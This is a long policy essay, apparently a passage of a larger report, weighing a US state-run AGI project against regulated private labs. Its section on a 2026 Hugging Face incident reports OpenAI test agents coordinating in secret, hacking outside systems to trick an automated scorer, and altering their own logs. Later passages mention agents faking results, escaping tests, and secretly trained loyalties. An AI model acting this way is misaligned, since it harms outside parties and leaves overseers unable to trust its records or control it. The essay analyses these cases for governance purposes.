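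Congress can also lose interest. NASA received 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, but its share fell to about 1% in less than a decade. An AI project could need larger data centres every year, and a new president or a budget dispute could interrupt it at any stage.

Operation Warp Speed is the best guide to how fast a national project could move, because the government began with companies that already had most of the expertise. It paid for manufacturing before the trials finished, but it left the companies separate. AstraZeneca's vaccine never received American authorisation, and Novavax's took until 2022, but Pfizer and Moderna succeeded quickly. An AI version could speed up access to power, permits and chips without merging the labs. It would give up the seven months gained from pooling but avoid the delays of a merger.

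A full merger makes most sense if AGI is only a year or two away, because the extra computing power could help before slower research outweighed the benefit. But that would leave very little time to pass a law, vet the staff and combine the labs. Four participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop thought AI might advance too quickly for the government to start a project at all.

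## Would one state project be safer than competing companies?

A national AGI project could be slower than private labs and still be worth having if it were safer. A single project could plausibly reduce the risk that people lose control of the AI, but it would probably increase the risk that a few people use the AI to take or keep power.

### Losing control of the AI

A single state project would have no American rival. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" stops any one lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A merged project could delay a model whose safety was in doubt for three months without losing customers to another American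 lab. China would still gain three months, so the project could accept such delays only while it was ahead.

Fewer projects would also mean fewer chances of a fatal mistake. Suppose each of four labs has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes its control, and one escape is enough for disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of disaster is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single project that is equally careful. The real difference would be smaller, because the labs use similar methods and would probably miss the same flaws. A merged project would also have only one place to secure, which would help protect its models from thieves who might run them without precautions.

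On the other hand, if a single project chose a method of controlling its AI that didn't work, no other American lab would be trying a different one. Competition can also improve safety. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rival labs have reasons to look for faults in one another's models. They may also publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors.

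Secrecy would make mistakes harder for outsiders to find. In December 1949 the government's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine, apparently to practise detecting Soviet plants. People living downwind learned of it only in 1986, when the government published old documents.

A state project can also put military goals ahead of caution. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime bomb plants, put weapons ahead of civilian electricity, according to an opinion piece excerpted by OODA Loop. In 1954 the commission tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was about two and a half times as powerful as its scientists had predicted. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

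But some military programmes are careful. The US Navy has run reactors on its ships since 1955 and reports that none has had an accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the reactor programme for three decades, was strict about training and design, and the Navy could have lost a submarine and its crew if a reactor failed. Commanders would have a similar reason for care if they thought an AI might escape, but those who thought this was science fiction would probably see safety tests as a delay.

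### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a company losing control of its AI. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, some of which may be impossible to solve. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards in its public products and gave some agents far more time to reason than customers get.

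About 1,200 agents used an OpenAI file-sharing system as a message board, exchanging 70,000 messages, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that the agents could already produce an answer to any problem without solving it properly. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. They also altered the logs of their own actions.

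OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing at the time, as this timeline from Forlini shows.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to check on its own data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
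| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents are responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI later accepted that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety and ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but had made only 27 public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

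No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has a point, since METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

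The attack shows that a leading lab gave powerful agents difficult tasks before it could monitor them properly. This is consistent with competition making labs careless, but it doesn't prove that competition was the cause. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. A government team testing the same models would therefore face the same technical problem, though it might spend more time on it if nobody was pressing the team to beat China.

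Outsiders learned a lot about the attack because a private company was responsible. Hugging Face published its own investigation. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, although it asked them to examine only one week of events that began in May. California could sue. If a secret federal project had been responsible, Hugging Face would still have noticed the break-in, but officials could have classified the cause. A state also cannot normally use its consumer laws against the federal government.

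### What a merger would do to power

An AI that perfectly obeys its owners could still be very dangerous. Today, anyone who wants to seize a country by force needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do their work, a much smaller group might succeed, so who gives the AI its orders would matter as much as whether it follows them.

Forethought examines this danger alongside racing and theft. It finds that one project would reduce competition among Western labs, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain separate labs, and teams inside a merged project might still compete. The effect on the race with China is unclear. A longer American lead would leave more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, but China might respond by merging its own labs or trying to slow the United States down,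 for example by blockading Taiwan. Even with a bigger lead, a pause might be politically harder if the US government had justified the project as a way to beat China.

Having fewer systems to defend might not make a merged project more secure, because the project would attract earlier and more serious attacks and could have as many staff and buildings as the separate labs. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to protect models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and a strong reason to try.

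The clearest effect is on power, which a merger would concentrate in three ways.

- It would remove the other labs, which have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing.
- It would reduce everyone else's access to advanced AI. Competing labs have to sell their best models to keep up with one another, while a monopoly could keep its best model for itself.
- It would tie the project more closely to the government. A president who has to deal with several labs can't be deeply involved in all of them, but could be in one.

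A merger would also make secret loyalties easier to hide, because fewer independent experts would be able to find them. An AI has a secret loyalty if it has been trained to serve one person or group without anyone else knowing.

Forethought concludes that it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad". Its best guess is that merging the labs would do more harm than good, because the extra concentration of power would probably outweigh the benefits. It says this guess might be wrong if separate labs are impossible to secure, if regulation fails to restrain them, or if China lacks the chips to respond to a merger. The guess also depends on its view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its designers didn't intend, is below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could accept the rest of the reasoning and still prefer one project.

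Events since 2024 have strengthened both sides of the argument. China's chip shortage makes it less able to match a merger of American labs, which favours centralising. But the Pentagon's attempt to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms makes close ties between an AI project and the government look more dangerous.

Forethought thinks the government could stop one private lab from gaining a decisive advantage by making it sell the weights of older models to its competitors. The lab would have to offer models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, this would leave competitors up to 11 months behind. That gap is longer than the present American lead over China, so the rule would do little good if an advantage of a few months could be decisive.

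### Chief executives already have this power

A chief executive who controlled a superintelligence could be as dangerous as a president, and voters could neither elect nor remove that person. Boards and shareholders are often a weak check. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Separate companies do limit the government, though. After the Pentagon punished Anthropic, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure too, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In a single state project, staff who objected could resign, but they would have no independent American frontier lab to join.

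But the Pentagon quickly found a willing supplier in OpenAI, so competition is a weaker check than you would expect from the number of labs. Competition works better against someone who hopes to hold power through exclusive control of AI, because other labs could use similarly capable models to detect or resist the plot.

Nationalisation would give AI to a government that already has an army, police and prisons, so it would do more than move power from billionaires to the public. A chief executive would first have to gain control of those institutions, perhaps by corrupting the AI that the government buys. The risk of someone using AI to seize power therefore seems higher with a state project than with several closely supervised companies, but it may be no higher than with one company that is far ahead of all the others.

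### The case against state ownership

Adam Thierer rejects every form of government ownership, including minority stakes, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He argues that officials would choose which companies and methods to support, and that companies would work harder to please them than to improve their products. His best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run the board, concluded that it protected existing airlines so much that the country would be better off without it. Congress abolished it in 1985.

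Thierer also worries about free speech. According to the R Street Institute essay, the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Similar pressure on an AI company could change its models' answers. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has warned that AI under government control would "curate reality" and could enforce ideological conformity (Fortune, 2026).

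The speech argument is good because millions of people may come to rely on a few models for information. Thierer says less about losing control of AI. He counts "extensive review procedures" and licensing among the harms of nationalisation, although they are also the usual ways to restrain a private lab. He would manage AI's risks with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, which might not be enough if a lab's internal tests could endanger other companies.

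### The case from the left

The journalist Spencer Ackerman also fears concentrated power but wants the state to take over the labs. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. He relies partly on industry insiders, such as an Anthropic researcher who sees more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. In his view, it makes no sense to let private companies decide whether to take that risk.

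Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* describes how the government could take over AI companies when the AI bubble bursts and they ask for public money. The government could use the Defense Production Act to pay them barely more than nothing for their services, or put them into receivership. The essay adds that Congress could help by restoring the president's lapsed power to requisition property. Some readers took the essay as a call for a bailout, so three days later Ackerman (2026) explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing, because this is "a sovereignty question, and the people must win".

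Confiscation without payment would conflict with the Fifth Amendment. The essay suggests that packing the Supreme Court, or threatening to, might overcome the 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. This is the weakest part of the plan, because that ruling also protects the public from presidents. Someone who fears a reactionary oligarchy should worry about giving its political allies both the labs and a compliant court.

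Others on the left have similar doubts. Jacobin (2026), a socialist magazine, argues that nationalisation alone would "deepen and reproduce the worst harms of AI under the current administration", and that the people AI affects should have a say in governing it. The forum post *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously* describes some form of nationalisation as an appealing way to ease the arms race, but acknowledges that an AI under democratic control could still be misaligned.

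*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, justifies his proposed 50% stake by arguing that the companies trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge. That is a reason to share the profits, which taxes could also do. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) proposes taxing AI and separately creating a "public option", models that public institutions build and run alongside private ones. Switzerland has built one, called Apertus. A public option would give people an alternative to the companies without giving the government a monopoly, but it would not stop a private lab from building something dangerous.

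### Is government control coming anyway?

Some people think whether the government should take control matters less than how and when it will. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that national security officials will not ignore a technology that could change the balance of power. They might first ask labs for informal updates, then demand more as AGI seemed closer. According to the post, government control would have the real benefit of leaving fewer groups with dangerous AI, but it could also make the race more hostile and put too much power in a few hands. If government control is largely inevitable, it may be better for governments to act while they can still limit the spread of AGI.

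The same post draws on three past attempts to control a technology. Governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, had some success with missile technology and failed with cryptography. Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but the chips needed for training are easier to track, so AI might be easier to control than cryptography but harder than nuclear weapons.

Industry leaders also take the possibility of nationalization seriously. Altman has said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, thinks "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs, as quoted in Fortune (2026).

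Forethought agrees that the government will want to be heavily involved, but denies that this makes a single project inevitable, since officials could use contracts and partnerships instead. Rising costs would reduce the number of labs, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second lab could split the market and still make a profit. The forecasters gave a government-led project only a 34% chance of being first to automate AI research, but that is high enough to justify designing the safeguards now, because officials who took over in a crisis would have little time to design them.

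### Which safeguards have worked before?

Plans for a safer state project usually require several people to approve important decisions, Congress to oversee the project, and the AI to follow rules about whom it obeys. Experience with nuclear weapons and intelligence agencies offers some evidence on each of these safeguards.

An AI project could split the key to its model weights among five people and require at least three of them to act together to unlock the weights. If each keyholder independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance of three or more being corrupt would be under 1%. American nuclear weapons have similar safeguards. Two officers in a missile launch centre must turn their keys together, and many weapons also need a code. Nobody has ever detonated an American nuclear weapon without authority.

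But the nuclear rules protect against rogue subordinates, not against the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. If the president could appoint and dismiss all five AI keyholders, they would hardly be independent. Congress and the courts could choose some of them, or different countries could hold the keys. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project that several governments would run together.

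**Oversight by Congress** has been better at correcting abuses than preventing them. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and plotted to assassinate foreign leaders. Congress then set up permanent intelligence committees and a special court to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush let the National Security Agency bypass that court. The administration told only a few members of Congress, and the public learned of it four years later from the *New York Times*. A group using AI to seize power might leave Congress less than four weeks to respond.

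**Rules on whom the AI obeys.** Developers could train a model to refuse clearly illegal orders, even from the president. The closest precedent is soldiers' duty to disobey such orders, which they have not always followed. In 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, and a helicopter crew that intervened saved only a few. Soldiers decide individually, but every copy of a model would respond in much the same way. If the training worked, a would-be dictator could not find a more obedient copy. However, if someone had secretly trained the model to be loyal to a particular person or group, every copy would have that loyalty.

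Nobody can yet reliably check a model for hidden loyalties, and the Hugging Face agents' altered logs show that a model's own records may not be enough. A government might also dislike the rule. The Pentagon has already insisted on using Claude for "all lawful uses", and it would probably object to a model that judged for itself what the law allowed.

Forethought suggests limiting what a state project may do. The project could train and test models but would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Forethought has not seen a plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring such limits.

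Inspectors have a good record when they don't answer to the organisation they inspect. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so Congress split those jobs in 1974. In 1987 the new regulator shut down Peach Bottom, a private nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The government's own weapons plants had much weaker outside supervision. Congress created a safety board for them in 1988, but it could only make recommendations. The following year, FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a government plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for bombs, to investigate environmental crimes.

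## Can the state protect security without running development?

In 1987, a regulator shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, which it did not own. Some people want a similar arrangement for AI, in which companies build the models while the government sets rules, inspects the labs and stops work that is too dangerous. People who hold this view can still treat AGI as a national security matter. For example, Amodei of Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence", but he wants companies to keep building them.

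### What binds the labs now

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for. Staff should watch for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking while they train and run a model. A second internal team and an outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

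The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the accord refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it "a start". Basu also notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord gives nobody outside a company the power to reverse such a decision.

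Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its job is to coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Trump announced no new powers for it, but some of its members already have power over the labs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies for deceiving consumers, and Emil Michael negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic.

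The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with their developers. Its predecessor signed the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They were voluntary and gave officials no power to stop a release, even after a bad result. Outside evaluators now also work inside some labs. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, and it can also ask them to delay publication.

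Three states have gone further and passed laws. The table's New York and Illinois details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Measure | What it involves | Does it bind the labs? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination of federal agencies | No |
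| Government testing | Tests by agreement with developers | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Only as far as each company agrees |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 |
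| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Yes, from January 2027 |

The state laws mostly require labs to write down what they do and report what goes wrong. None requires a lab to get permission before it trains or releases a model. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them.

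Congress could also override these laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises an administration proposal that would replace state AI laws with federal standards and create no new regulator. If Congress passed it without strong federal rules, the labs would have fewer binding duties than they have now.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

About two weeks before he signed the accord, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the labs to slow down. He gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, and he feared that it would advance too fast for people to understand and control. After a swarm of misaligned agents attacked Hugging Face, he also worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds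 of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models cheat and deceive, so researchers could use the extra time to learn why. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

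His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its models and training methods. They check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of other labs.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors that agree to slow down could face antitrust suits, for example.
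3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

The evaluators come first because a lab has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for federal legislation. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. These last two provisions go far beyond the state laws. They resemble Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed limit on AI-assisted research inside a government project, but Amodei would apply them to private companies. He says Anthropic has begun to follow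 parts of the framework voluntarily.

Amodei still opposes a complete halt. He considers it infeasible, and he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would keep export controls on chips while talking to China about safety.

### Who should write the rules?

Anthropic had also been circulating a bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

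The court test is a serious weakness. In July, OpenAI took 12 days to find out that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A government lawyer who knew less than OpenAI could hardly have proved beforehand that the danger was imminent. The operator of a nuclear plant must show that the plant is safe before getting a licence. A similar rule for the most capable models would put the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence.

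In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected in September to letting Amodei shape the rules. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but points out that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. He also expects the company to revise its proposals if they hinder it.

Karpf doubts that the evaluators would stay independent of the lab. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but the government requires those supervisors to be there. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the lab staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at the lab, and that evaluators who earn the same will depend on people with money in the company. He compares them to the accountants at Arthur Andersen,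 who approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

These are good reasons to make the evaluators answer to a public authority, which could choose them, pay them and protect them from dismissal, but much weaker reasons to reject embedded evaluation. Amodei himself wants governments to require it. But a legal mandate is not enough if officials hesitate to use it. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 open findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems.

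A regulator would also have to recruit people who understand frontier AI. A national AGI project would have the same problem, but a regulator needs far fewer people. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh suggests borrowing experts from universities and nonprofits, which could keep paying most of their salaries. He also proposes a joint committee of Congress that would spend two years investigating the labs, with its own expert staff and the power to demand confidential information. Someone other than the labs would then know enough to write a bill.

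### Does any regulation lose the race?

Leavy (2026) criticises Amodei's plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy thinks a country can win in AI either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight models on which everyone else builds. China is already ahead in open-weight models, and he cites a report that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. He thinks inspections, tests before release and a duty to withdraw faulty models would cripple American open-weight models, because nobody can recall a file that millions of people have copied.

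Leavy is right that a recall rule works poorly for open-weight models. But the government could apply the rule only to the most capable models, which are mostly closed. Companies could then still release the weights of older models to compete with Qwen.

The larger the American lead, the longer American labs can slow down without falling behind China. Suppose they are a year away from some dangerous capability and Chinese labs are three to seven months behind them. If only the Americans slow down, they can take three to seven extra months before China gets there first. That is much less than the year or two Amodei wants. Democratic countries could slow down for a year without China if tighter chip controls lengthened the lead to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible, or if Chinese labs also slowed down because they had fewer new American models to copy. Otherwise, a slowdown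 that long would require China's agreement.

But most regulation would set labs back far less than a year's delay would. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the California and New York proposals. He guessed that OpenAI would spend $25 million a year on safety tests, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train GPT-6. People at the labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of rules. With that 2% reduction, an American model that would have been ten times as large as China's best would be 9.8 times as large.

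This would shorten the American lead by about three days, according to the formula that links computing power to months, if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If Alexander's 1% were really 10%, the loss would be about two weeks. Regulation would have to roughly double the cost of training to erase a three-month lead. Selling China enough chips to cut a tenfold American advantage to twofold would shorten the lead by nearly eight months, according to the same formula.

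Alexander's estimate is rough, and it does not cover a deliberate slowdown like Amodei's. He also warns that some rules could do much more damage by discouraging people from using AI. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in important decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. China is trying to win by using AI across its economy, so rules that burden thousands of small users could help China more than rules that burden a few rich labs.

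Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the more general belief that a country must give up safety rules to win, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that moving faster makes the country safer. He rejects all three, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for investors, and that deregulation makes it easier for others to get dangerous tools.

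If China can catch up within months, deregulation gains the US little, but a unilateral slowdown could also lose the lead within months. Abiri's evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental rules, which he credits with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, though subsidies also helped both. His safety argument is more convincing. An unregulated lab that trains a model to help people make biological weapons endangers Americans even if China never catches up.

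### Four plans for reaching AGI

In a 2025 guest essay on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh sorts the possible routes to AGI into four plans. The project's staff mostly agreed with the essay, though tentatively.

| Plan | Who is in charge | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| A: international deal | Governments, chiefly the US and China | They agree to slow down and check that nobody is secretly training larger models |
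| B: "burn the lead" | US government | It builds a lead of at least a year, then spends the lead on safety research done by AI |
| C: lab-led slowdown | One or more fairly cautious companies | They gather computing power to get ahead, then use the time they gain for safety |
| D: race of labs | Competing companies | The leading company doesn't worry about losing control, and only a few of its staff do |

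Marsh ranks the deal first because a government-led race has no good ending. The United States could use a decisive advantage to impose its will on China. It could hand power to AI systems that nobody fully trusts, perhaps to win sooner. China might see either coming and escalate, possibly to a world war. The two countries could still make a deal, but it would be harder to verify after years of hostile chip production. A government race would also put more power in a few hands, since leaders could use the race to justify secrecy. Marsh thinks a deal would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe by about half or more.

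He still prefers a government race to a race of labs. He thinks that without oversight, at least one lab would almost certainly rush towards a superintelligence it could not control. An American company might also alarm China nearly as much as the American government would, so leaving the race to companies would not make war much less likely.

This argument for government involvement mainly supports oversight. If a regulator could stop a reckless lab, the main objection to a race between companies would be much weaker, even without a government takeover of development. None of Marsh's four plans includes this option, though his government-led plan could use private labs.

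A government-led race is hard to carry out now because it needs a lead of at least a year, and the United States has a lead of three to seven months. The plan would also involve sabotaging Chinese projects that refused to cooperate, which Marsh warns could plausibly lead to a world war.

When Marsh wrote, he could find only a handful of people in the federal government who understood AGI, and he thought a deal was the least likely of his four plans. Washington has since become more alarmed, but the voluntary accord leaves the country closer to a race between labs than to a government-led project.

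### What a deal with China would have to check

A US–China deal could fail if either country hid chips or trained forbidden models on chips the other knew about. Marsh has a proposal for each problem.

He wants a registry of who owns every advanced AI chip and where it is, to guard against hidden chips. American intelligence agencies could start by looking for data centres, which are large and give off a lot of heat. The government could use the Defense Production Act to collect information at home, then compare its records with a Chinese registry.

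Even a fairly small hidden stock of chips could be dangerous. By ChinaTalk's count, a tenth of the chips that Chinese companies can use would equal 280,000 H100s. Running at one site for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, these could do about 10^27 operations, roughly 50 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Better algorithms would let the same chips train a stronger model each year, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller stocks.

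Marsh wants to prevent the misuse of known chips with equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Unplugging the chips would be simpler, but the labs would lose most of their income and lobby hard against the deal. The government would pay for research into the equipment, test it in small data centres and train a few thousand installers and auditors. No one has yet shown that such equipment can withstand a state determined to cheat.

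He would begin with a much smaller deal, in which the two countries share information about their progress and inspect each other's large data centres without limiting what either can build. Waiting would make verification harder, because China is making more of its own chips and the number of chips to count worldwide is growing.

Official talks have not reached this point. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warnings (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments then said they would set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits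 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

A week later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). But in November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). An incident channel could stop Beijing from mistaking a runaway American AI agent for a deliberate attack, but nothing the governments have announced would limit training or allow inspections.

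Other countries might want a say. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that Amodei's coalition is too narrow for dangers as large as he describes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and an international body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body might have more legitimacy than a deal between the two superpowers, but it could do little unless both let its inspectors in.

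### When rules would not be enough

Outside review works only while evaluators can keep up with the labs. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it increases by about 23% in a month, so a review that takes a month still covers a model close to the lab's best. If AI progress were ten times faster, effective compute would grow eightfold in that month, and the review would be out of date by the time it was finished. An inspector with the power to stop work immediately could help for a while. But if officials had to decide every few days what a lab should train next, they would in effect be running the lab. Formal state control would at least make clear who was responsible.

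A company could also become too powerful to regulate. If it were far ahead of its competitors, it might hide what its best model could do, and a regulator without a comparable model might not find out. If that model could defeat the state's defences, fines and court orders would do little to restrain the company. The government would then have good reason to take custody of the model before the company could use it, but the model would be just as dangerous in the hands of officials without independent oversight.

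The government might also have to step in if companies could not protect an extremely dangerous model, or if investors stopped paying for data centres. China might accept a deal only if each country moved its largest training runs to a single inspected site, which a state project could do more easily than several rival companies.

The weakness of today's rules does not yet justify a takeover, because Congress has not tried binding ones. Congress could prepare for the harder cases by deciding in advance when the president may pool the labs' chips and for how long. Marsh is wary of such a law. It might persuade China to make a deal by showing that the United States was ready to race, but it might instead make racing more attractive to Washington and alarm Beijing before anyone had used it.
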